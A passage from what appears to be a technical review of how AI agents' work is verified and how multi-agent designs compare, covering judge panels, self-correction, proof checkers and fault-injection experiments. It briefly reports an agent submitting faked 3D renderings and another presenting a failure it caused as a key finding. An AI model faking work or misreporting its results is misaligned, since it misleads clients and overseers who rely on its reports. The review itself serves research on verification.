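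How long to keep trying therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, an accepted answer is worth returning only if its chance of being right is more than c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is four. With c at four, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. At higher values of c, it was sometimes best not to try at all. The models are old and the original tests covered few cases, so these numbers won't apply to a current coding agent.

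### The same tests, a stronger generator

Iyengar's study reanalyses public data from 26 models and several kinds of verifier. One result seems at first to contradict the finding about weak models. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often their wrong programs passed.

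Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that were accepted. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, the acceptance rates just given imply that 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model is still the better choice, but the tests accept a much larger share of its wrong programs, probably because its remaining mistakes are subtler.

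A verifier that worked well on last year's model may therefore misjudge this year's. The Center for AI Safety found this when it tested whether AI judges could replace the human reviewers of its Remote Labor Index, which gives agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as 3D modelling and video. The reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), AI judges calibrated on older models overstated GPT-5.5's results almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5 times, although they ranked the models roughly correctly. Judging such work takes many of the same skills as doing it. In one project, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

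When a verifier gives a score instead of a verdict, the designer can compensate by adjusting the passing score. Iyengar compared 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. At a fixed passing score, 16 of them let through more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion one. After Iyengar reset the passing score so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, only nine of the 19 let through more wrong answers from the larger model, about as many as expected by chance. Designers can't make this adjustment with tests that only pass or fail a program.

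An agent that catches only a third of the real faults in a piece of work may still be useful for improving it, but it is dangerous as the final judge. In the latest round of the Remote Labor Index, a critic agent opened the finished files, compared them with the client's brief and sent faults back to the worker agent. Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% of projects to the human reviewers' satisfaction, up from 2.5% for the best system eight months earlier. The Center credits the critic with turning a larger budget into better work. But the results don't isolate the critic's contribution, because the models had also improved and Fable 5 had three times the budget of the other new models.

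### When more judges help

A panel of judges amplifies whatever most of its members believe about an answer, which can make the accepted answers less accurate. In an example from Iyengar's paper, 60% of wrong answers are convincing enough to fool a judge 75% of the time, and the other 40% fool a judge 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel that decides by majority accepts about 60%, because it accepts nearly all the convincing ones and none of the others. If the generator is right 40% of the time, and the single judge and the panel both accept 90% of right answers, replacing the judge with the panel lowers the accuracy of accepted answers from 56% to 50%.

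A larger panel makes accepted answers less trustworthy if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar tested this with eight language models that had judged answers by a Llama model, treating each call as a draw from the eight. On the competition problems of MATH-500, a single call accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, while the majority of nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, much as Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Using nine calls instead of one changed the system's success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, so on these problems the extra calls did little harm but were mostly wasted.

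On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges were less likely to wrongly accept the same answers. With nine calls, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Success rose by 1.2 points when the judges had four candidate answers to choose from and by 4.8 points when they had 64.

Counting verdicts is also a crude way to use weak verifiers. A system called Weaver combines the verifiers' outputs into one score per answer. Its highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judges. On GPQA, though, Weaver's choice was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge's choice.

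The best level of strictness also varies, depending on how many attempts the agent gets. With one attempt at each issue in SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, an agent fixed 32.5% of them. When a language model screened out patches it rated more likely wrong than right, this fell to 25.1%, because the screen also removed good patches and the agent had no second attempt. With four or more attempts, fairly strict screening was the better choice.

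Iyengar proposes running a small pilot on tasks with known answers to estimate all these rates, then calculating how to divide the budget between attempts, models and checks. On new tasks, the best version of this method in each setting came within a percentage point of the best choice in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always adding judges, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The pilot has to resemble the real work, and a designer has to repeat it when the generator changes.

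### Agents that check their own answers

The simplest verifier is the agent that wrote the answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked four models to answer a question, look for problems in their answer and then answer again. On 200 grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, because the request for a review often led it to replace the right option with another plausible one.

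Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues showed that some of those experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This prevented the model from changing an answer that was already right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, the models couldn't identify which answers to leave unchanged. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, identifies reliable outside feedback and large-scale fine-tuning as conditions under which self-correction works.

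Newer models do better, mainly where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models with no outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a choice can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the clauses. The other tasks in this table are multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions:

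| Task and model | Accuracy before and after | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% → 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% → 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% → 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

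On SAT, the models corrected many wrong answers and spoiled almost no right ones. On the multiple-choice questions, these two models spoiled nearly as many answers as they corrected, and none of their changes in accuracy was statistically significant, though two of the other models did gain significantly on both sets. Within BBEH, accuracy tended to rise most on the kinds of problem whose answers are easiest to check. But a few lines of code can check a SAT answer perfectly, so an agent has little need for self-checking on the problems where it worked best. The study also doesn't compare a review with taking a vote over the same number of answers.

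Models that reason at length already revise as they go, so a separate review has less to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested self-correction methods on common-sense questions, maths and code. It found that they often improved accuracy, but that with reasoning models they helped little and took a lot of time.

### Does it help if another agent checks?

A model may fail to correct its own mistake because it can't recognize it, or because it doesn't go back over what it has written. To separate these causes, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. It defines a model's blind spot as the relative drop in its recovery rate from the first position to the second, so a model that recovered from 80% of mistakes in user messages and 28% in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%. The average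 across 14 open models without long reasoning was 64.5%. In one example, a model left "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected in its own reply but corrected the same claim from a user.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models were capable of correcting these errors. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Most ordinary datasets of model replies contain hardly any self-corrections, while datasets written by reasoning models often contain many. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), however, reports that even models without reasoning training can recover from errors planted in their reasoning. The results are compatible, since Tsui's models also recovered sometimes, though much less often than when the mistake came from a user.

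This seems to favour having a separate agent check the answer, since that agent didn't write it. But planted mistakes are easier to spot than natural ones. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as if they were a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Using a second copy of the same model therefore avoids a model's tendency not to correct its own answers, but the copy probably has the same gaps in knowledge and misses most of the same errors.

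*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error that a reviewer who read only the report would have had no reason to question. Epoch AI is a research group that tests models on its own staff's work. In one test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

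In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model might still rate its own substandard work highly, either because it favours text in its own style or because a mistaken idea of good work affects both its writing and its judging. Using another company's model as the judge would avoid the bias towards the writer's style, but that model might well share the mistaken idea. To tell which cause is at work, a designer can have several models rate the same unsigned pieces. If a model rates its own piece higher than the other models do, style is the likelier cause.

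### Checking the point where answers part ways

A judge that reads several long solutions has a lot of text to assess, most of which the solutions may have in common. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, narrow the job down:

1. Software splits each agent's solution into steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, which produces a tree.
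2. At each fork, an auditor (another language model) sees the steps that lead to the fork and the next few steps along each branch.
3. The auditor chooses the branch with the better reasoning and moves on to the next fork.
4. If more than one branch survives to the end with different answers, the auditor compares them again or solves the problem itself.

With small Llama and Qwen models, the auditor beat a majority vote by 3.2 percentage points on average across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks. In a debate system, for example, the vote averaged 56.3%, an ordinary AI judge 55.9% and the auditor 59.9%. A vote always fails when the majority is wrong, but on grade-school maths problems where this happened and some agent was right, the auditor found the right answer 65% of the time.

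Some of the gain may come from training the auditor. Yang and colleagues trained it on forks where one branch led to the right answer and one didn't, so that it wouldn't simply follow the more popular branch. The vote involved no such training. The method also depends on disagreement between agents. If every agent makes the same mistake at the same step, the tree has no fork there, so the auditor doesn't check that step.

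### Proof checkers

In mathematics, the programming language Lean can verify proofs, and it almost never accepts a wrong one. People or AI agents write theorems and proofs in Lean precisely enough for software to check them. A small core program confirms that every step follows from axioms or from definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it looks to a reader.

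If a checker never accepts a wrong proof, a generator that finds a valid proof on 1% of attempts needs 100 attempts on average, and the proof it ends up with is right. Stroebl and colleagues point out that rejecting some good proofs matters less, since the generator can try again. Errors also stop building up along a chain. If a proof needs 100 intermediate results and an agent proves each one correctly half the time, an unchecked chain has practically no chance of being right. With Lean checking each result, the agents need about 200 attempts in total and no error reaches the next step. Lean rejects invalid proofs whether the agents' mistakes are random, shared or deliberate, so these mistakes only waste time.

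Some things still need checking by other means. The core program could have a bug, though it is small enough for experts to inspect closely. A proof can rest on an extra axiom that its author slipped in, but Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. It is harder to check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers and defines division by zero as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

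Resampling makes this worse if agents write the statement as well as the proof. Suppose 5% of their formal statements contain a slip that makes them trivial to prove, and attempts to prove a faithful statement succeed 1% of the time. If the system writes a new statement for each attempt and stops at the first proof that Lean accepts, that proof will be of the intended theorem only 16% of the time. This is the same false-acceptance problem, except that the error is in the statement instead of the proof. The remedy is to settle on one statement before the search begins and have people read it and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

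### Where unit tests fall

Unit tests lie between a judge's opinion and a proof. They run the program, so a persuasive explanation can't sway them, but they check only the inputs that someone thought to include. Iyengar's figures give a rough idea of the range, though they come from different tasks:

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
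| One AI judge, competition maths | 93% | 51% | 1.8 |
| HumanEval's original tests, GPT-4o's programs | 100% | 31% | 3.2 |
| HumanEval's original tests, Vicuna-7B's programs | 100% | 1.5% | 67 |
| Proof checker, with the right statement | varies | practically 0% | practically unlimited |

The tests accept every right program because a program counts as right only if it passes them and the extended tests too.

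Averages like these hide large differences between tasks. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, the public tests rejected every wrong program on most problems but accepted many on a few. Stroebl and colleagues likewise traced most false acceptances to the tasks with the poorest tests. A team deciding where to add tests should therefore look for tasks with poor tests before strengthening tests that already work.

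Most real tasks don't come with tests, so agents often have to write their own. If one agent writes both the program and its tests, it can carry the same misunderstanding into both. The coding agents that made the circle mistake in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment would probably have written tests that expect the wrong circle. Those tests would pass the faulty programs and reject correct ones. Worked examples from the person who asked for the program are less likely to contain the same mistake.

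## Controlled comparisons of whole agent architectures

Each experiment covered so far tested one method, such as voting, debate or verification. Real systems combine these methods and also divide the work among agents, so a designer has to choose between whole architectures. As with debate, a fair comparison gives the single agent as much computation as the team.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the best-known comparison of this kind. Their first version covered 180 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. The figures below come from the revised version, which covers 260 combinations and six benchmarks. They compared five architectures:

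- Single agent: one agent works alone for up to ten iterations of reasoning and tool use.
- Independent: three agents work without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

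Every architecture had the same tools and task instructions. The researchers ran nine models on the first four benchmarks and a similar set on the other two. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Large gains and large losses

| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent | With an orchestrator | Relative change, all four team designs |
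|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 50 | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 100 | 31.8% | 31.9% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office software) | 100 | 62.9% | 62.1% | −11% to +6% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 100 | 56.8% | 28.2% | −70% to −39% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 20 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −15% to −2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 20 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% to +2% |

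An orchestrator raised success on Finance Agent by 28 percentage points (80.8% in relative terms) but lowered it on PlanCraft by almost 29 points (about 50%).

Averaged over the four team designs and six benchmarks, the relative change was −0.3%. It was this close to zero because gains on Finance Agent offset an average change of about −15% on the other five benchmarks. Averaging relative changes also makes the teams look better, because a gain of 28 points from a low starting score is a larger relative change than a loss of 29 points from a higher one.

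The execution traces, which record what the agents wrote and did, suggest why the two extremes differ. On a financial question, one agent analysed news, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

On PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. The team split this short job among three agents. One looked up the recipe, one checked the inventory and one did the crafting. The first two contributed almost nothing, since any agent can look up a recipe in one step and see the inventory. Each crafting action also changes the inventory, so one agent's plan may be out of date by the time another acts on it.

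Most of the gain on Finance Agent didn't require an orchestrator, though. The three independent agents, whose outputs the system simply joined together, raised success to about 55%. Covering more material may help on the financial questions, or the single agent may have had too little budget.

### How equal were the budgets?

Kim and colleagues state that all the systems had the same total reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's iteration limits, which were ten for the single agent, 27 in total for the three debating agents, and 45 in total for the orchestrator's three agents.

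The single agent took 7.2 turns per task, the independent agents 11.4, the debating agents 26.1, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. The single agent and the centralised team had nearly the same average success rate, but the single agent achieved about three times as much success per token, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for interpreting unequal comparisons like this one. If a single agent does at least as well as a team while using no more resources, the team has no advantage at that level of resources. If the team does better, we can credit the teamwork only if the single agent had at least as many resources available. By this rule, the losses on PlanCraft are still valid evidence against the teams, but some or all of the gain on Finance Agent could come from extra computation.

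Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns and concluded that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning. But the curve doesn't separate the effect of team size from that of team design, since three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three debating agents took 26.1. When the researchers varied team size directly, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams peaked at a smaller size and the centralised team gained little beyond five agents.

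The study also tested teams that mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. In all three model families, a strong model helped more as a worker than as the orchestrator, by 2 to 5 points. On 100 tasks, differences that small could easily be chance.

### Do independent agents amplify errors 17 times?

The paper's most quoted finding is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and agents with an orchestrator only 4.4 times. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a Google Research blog post about the paper, describes these figures as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

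Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 figure from tokens in the execution traces. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. The revised paper distinguishes the figure from the ratio of error rates on whole tasks, which is about 1.1 to 1.3.

Another measure in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while designs that let agents check each other's work made 22.7% fewer. That reduction is hard to reconcile with an orchestrator multiplying errors by 4.4, unless the two figures measure quite different things.

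The amplification factor is also a weak predictor of performance. In a regression on all 260 configurations, neither the factor (p = 0.66) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.33) was significant. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant, with high-factor designs doing relatively worse on tasks that one agent already handled well. However, the researchers estimated one factor per architecture and applied it to every benchmark, so the regression can't separate the effect of error amplification from the effects of other differences between the architectures.

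The independent design concatenates the three agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so a mistake by any one agent can end up in the final answer. The 17.2 figure is therefore not evidence against majority voting.

Independent agents can do better than a single agent even without a vote. In later tests on BrowseComp-Plus, independent Gemini 3 Pro agents scored 40%, compared with 36% for a single agent, but independent GPT-5.2 agents scored 35%, compared with 45% for a single agent.

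### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The threshold comes from their regression. If z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × z

This is zero when z is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the estimate of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the other coefficient held fixed, the turning point could be anywhere in the corresponding range, from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

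The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark are correlated. A cluster-robust test accounts for this by treating the data as six groups instead of 260 independent observations. The main effect of the single agent's success rate remained significant (p = 0.004), but this only means that every architecture tends to do better on tasks where one agent does well. The threshold depends on the interaction between that success rate and the number of agents, which lost significance (p = 0.105). The main effect doesn't measure the effect of adding agents, although the paper presents it as confirmation that teams stop helping.

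Better evidence comes from a separate check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where the paper reports that the threshold predicted correctly 94% of the time. Its published results list 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The threshold is right for 17 of them if teams are represented by the best of the four team designs, and for 15 if they are represented by the average of the four.

The check is more convincing for strong single agents than for weak ones:

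| Single agent's success | Best of four team designs was better | Average of four team designs was better |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 45% or above | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Comparing the best of four team scores with one single-agent score favours the teams. If all five architectures were equally good, the best team would beat the single agent about four times in five by luck, so nine wins out of nine is weak evidence that teams help weak agents. The same advantage makes it more telling that the best team beat a strong single agent only once.

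With only 20 tasks per benchmark, though, each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Some single agents probably scored above 45% by luck, and an equally good team would then seem worse.

The benchmark averages also include exceptions above and below the threshold. On Workbench, a single agent was above the threshold with a 62.9% success rate, yet debating agents succeeded 66.4% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent was well below the threshold at 34.4%, yet adding an orchestrator lowered success to 27.8%.

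The journal version, Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The rule is reasonable because a designer whose single agent already does well should expect less from a team and test before building one, but the evidence doesn't support treating 45% as the point where teams stop being useful.

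The full regression is not much better as a guide. Kim and colleagues report that it picks the best architecture for 87% of configurations left out of the fit. But for three language models not used in the fit, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid design would always be best, and it never was. The coordination measurements also barely improved the predictions. The full regression explained 37.3% of the variation in held-out data, compared with 36.0% for a simpler one that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents.

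### One agent with the same budget

Other comparisons from 2026 mostly find that a team's advantage shrinks or disappears when the single agent gets a similar budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results on 516 team configurations from nine studies, including those by Kim and by Choi. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer, 53 no longer favoured the team once the single agent could sample several answers. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents that sampled several answers or had a matched budget. The gap was 1.2 points in comparisons that explicitly matched budgets, which came from only two of the studies.

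These averages show how much the choice of comparison matters. They don't show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and the nine are not a systematic sample.

Matching a debate's budget also takes more samples than it might seem, because each agent has to read the others' answers. For K agents and T rounds, PACE gives the number of separate answers that would use the same number of tokens:

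K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the response's share of the tokens in one separate attempt, and the prompt makes up the rest. If r is one half, the usual debate of three agents and three rounds produces nine responses but uses as many tokens as 15 separate attempts, so the fair comparison is a vote over 15 separate answers.

In *PACE*'s experiment, five copies of a small Llama model debated 250 exam questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, so the debate used more tokens without a measurable benefit.

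*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) matches budgets most closely. It fixed the number of thinking tokens and compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless something impaired its ability to use its context. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's summary, teams led by 7.7 points with a budget of 100 thinking tokens but trailed by 1.2 to 3.5 points at 500 or more. The average difference across all budgets was less than one point, so the results are closer to a tie than the title suggests.

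The result also depends on the task. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on ten benchmarks, all using GPT-4.1. Debate scored 9.7 points higher than the single agent on HumanEval's short programming tasks, but overall it scored 2.0 points lower and used 1.39 times as many tokens. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two agents did worse than one on more than 650 software tasks that required cooperation.

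More expensive teams of agents are not reliably better. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin et al., 2026) compared the costs and scores of several systems on graduate-level science questions. MAS-Zero, which designs a new team for each problem, scored 86.7% with GPT-5 for $637. A vote over several GPT-5 answers scored 87.3% for $46, and a single answer scored 87.1% for $7.

But with two of the four models, a cheaper team called DyLAN did better than voting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 87.3% for $57, while voting scored 83.1% for $87. Extra computation can't explain this gain, at least on this one set of questions.

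*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich et al., 2026) conflicts with most of these findings. Wunderlich and colleagues tuned the number of agents, the number of rounds and the model size to find the most accurate setting for each amount of computation. Multi-agent systems performed best, especially a mixture of agents, in which several agents answer and later agents read those answers and write improved versions. The gains were largest on hard tasks, reaching 9 percentage points at 15 to 20 times the computation of a single answer.

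In the Llama experiment, by contrast, a mixture of agents scored 7.2 points below voting at the same number of tokens. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since the Llama experiment tested one fixed setup. Tuning may also have favoured the multi-agent systems, which have more settings to try and so more chances for one to look good by luck.

### When agents know different things

In most of these comparisons, every agent's prompt contains the same information. Messages between agents can help an agent use that information, but they can't add to it. A team has more to gain when each agent has information the others lack.

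Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which agents chose among four candidates. Every agent saw the same four clues, which favoured a wrong candidate. Six more clues favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. A single Llama agent that saw all ten clues chose correctly 92.5% of the time.

Five agents that each had only some of the clues were right 18.2% of the time after a debate, which is worse than guessing. A vote over 30 separate answers from such agents used about as many tokens and was right only 1.0% of the time. Debate therefore did much better than voting, as one would expect when no voter has enough information. But in 94% of the puzzles, at least one agent failed to mention a clue that at least one other agent lacked.

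Even the improvement over voting may not be due to the messages' content. Replacing the messages with ones from unrelated puzzles raised accuracy to 24.8%, about the same as chance. The irrelevant messages seem to have made agents less likely to agree on the wrong candidate. The experiment tested only one small model, and stronger models may share information more fully. Still, giving one agent all the evidence worked far better than splitting it among agents, and it took only 777 tokens.

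### What equal budgets leave open

Matching architectures on one resource usually leaves others unequal. Three agents working in parallel may use as many tokens as one agent but finish sooner, so a designer who cares about speed could reasonably choose the team even if it is no more accurate.

The best design can also change with the size of the token budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested this by dividing up to 100 million tokens among one to ten separate sessions of Kimi K2.7 on a packing puzzle. One session did best with a small budget, but an intermediate number of sessions did better with a larger one. A single session's rate of improvement began to fall at about 38 million tokens, which suggested using three sessions for the full 100 million.

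The choice of model can also reverse the result. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system for writing programs with proofs that they work, compared one agent working step by step with a team that split the proof into smaller goals. The team did better with Gemini 3, but the single agent did better with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. The single agent was especially efficient when computation was scarce. On larger sorting programs, the team kept improving its files over hundreds of model calls. The evidence from those larger runs is anecdotal, but they had a proof checker to catch errors along the way, which most of the teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment lacked.

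## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

Researchers can learn what happens to a particular mistake after an agent makes it by planting the mistake themselves. Comparing architectures by their success rates doesn't show this. Researchers run a task normally, run it again with one message altered or one disruptive agent added, and compare the results. Engineers have long tested hardware and networks this way and call it fault injection.

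A common score is the share of tasks that the system completes without the fault and still completes with it. This measures how well the system tolerates a fault, not how often such faults arise. A fault that ruins 80% of the runs where it occurs, but occurs in only one in 10,000, does less damage overall than a fault that ruins 5% of the runs where it occurs but occurs in one in ten.

### Lost and damaged messages

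Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, carried out more than 29,000 runs, most of them with a fault in a message between agents. The tasks ranged from online shopping to software repair. The researchers compared three designs:

- Sequential: a worker's evidence goes to a verifier, which passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
- Flat: the same, plus a second line that carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.
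- Hierarchical: a supervisor gives the task to a worker, then checks the evidence and decides.

With a planted fault, the flat design succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the sequential design and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Nearly all of the flat design's advantage came from faults in the handoff of evidence, because its second path still carried an undamaged copy. When a fault blocked the request to the worker or the worker's own observations, the designs did about equally well. A spare path also doesn't help if the same fault affects every path.

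A system can also recover by looking up lost information again. In 110 runs on website administration tasks, the sequential and hierarchical designs lost an observation partway through. In 82 of these runs, the worker later received another copy of the table it needed, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without another copy all failed. Switching to the flat design rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching the language model rescued at most 4.5%.

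Incomplete messages were harder to notice than missing ones. When part of a message was missing, 76% of the resulting failures gave no immediate warning, while every failure gave one when the evidence never arrived. A run could count as a failure in this study even if its answer was right. This happened in one run only because the message lacked required evidence.

### Turning off the check

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 kinds of fault in three existing systems running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. When messages were duplicated or misdirected, MetaGPT, a system for writing code, still completed more than 93% of the tasks it had completed without the fault, because ordinary software filters such messages out. Each agent in MetaGPT builds on the previous one's work, and unworkable plans reduced that figure to 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5.

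Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables, completed more than 89% of its tasks despite the same kind of fault. Its judge agent checks each answer and sends faulty ones back for revision. The comparison suggests that repeated checking and revising helps, but the two systems were also doing different tasks.

A test within Table-Critic gives better evidence. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the agent that writes the answers, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the system completed only 6% of the tasks it had completed without the planted errors, compared with 71% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and flagged them. GPT-5 was more accurate without the faults, so designers can't assume that a more accurate model makes a system more robust.

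Adding checks has the opposite effect. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), letting agents challenge each other's work and adding an inspector corrected up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. A hierarchical design coped best with faulty agents, losing 5.5% of its performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other designs. Systems described as hierarchical can tolerate faults very differently, however. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical design did poorly, but it had only one worker, while the one in the earlier paper had two agents that exchanged messages below the one in charge.

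### Agreeing on a number

Faults can also stop a group from reaching any decision. *Can AI Agents Agree?* tests this with a game. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In each round, the agents each announce a number and a reason, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No agent has any reason to prefer a particular number.

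Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. The choice of model mattered more than the number of agents, since Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Many runs failed because they ran out of rounds. A warning in the prompt that some agents might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although every agent was honest in both cases.

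A few lines of code would solve this version of the game in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number announced. These failures are therefore another reason to use ordinary software to reach agreement.

The researchers then added between one and four disruptive agents to a group of eight honest ones. Even one made the group succeed far less often. The honest agents usually failed by not finishing (a loss of liveness) rather than by settling on an invalid number (a loss of safety). The stopping rule partly explains this, because its two-thirds threshold counts the disruptive agents too. With three or four of them in the group, stopping takes eight votes, so if the disruptive agents never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must do so in the same round.

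The disruptive agents couldn't send different messages to different receivers, so a full Byzantine attack could do more damage. The experiment also covered only two small models and one disruptive strategy, with 25 runs per setting. Stronger models may agree much more often.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

The classical bound for agreement allows fewer than a third of the agents to be faulty. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report a protocol that works when six of seven agents are faulty, or 85.7%. It weights answers by confidence:

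1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score.
2. Agents adopt the answer of a neighbour whose score is higher than their own.
3. The system returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

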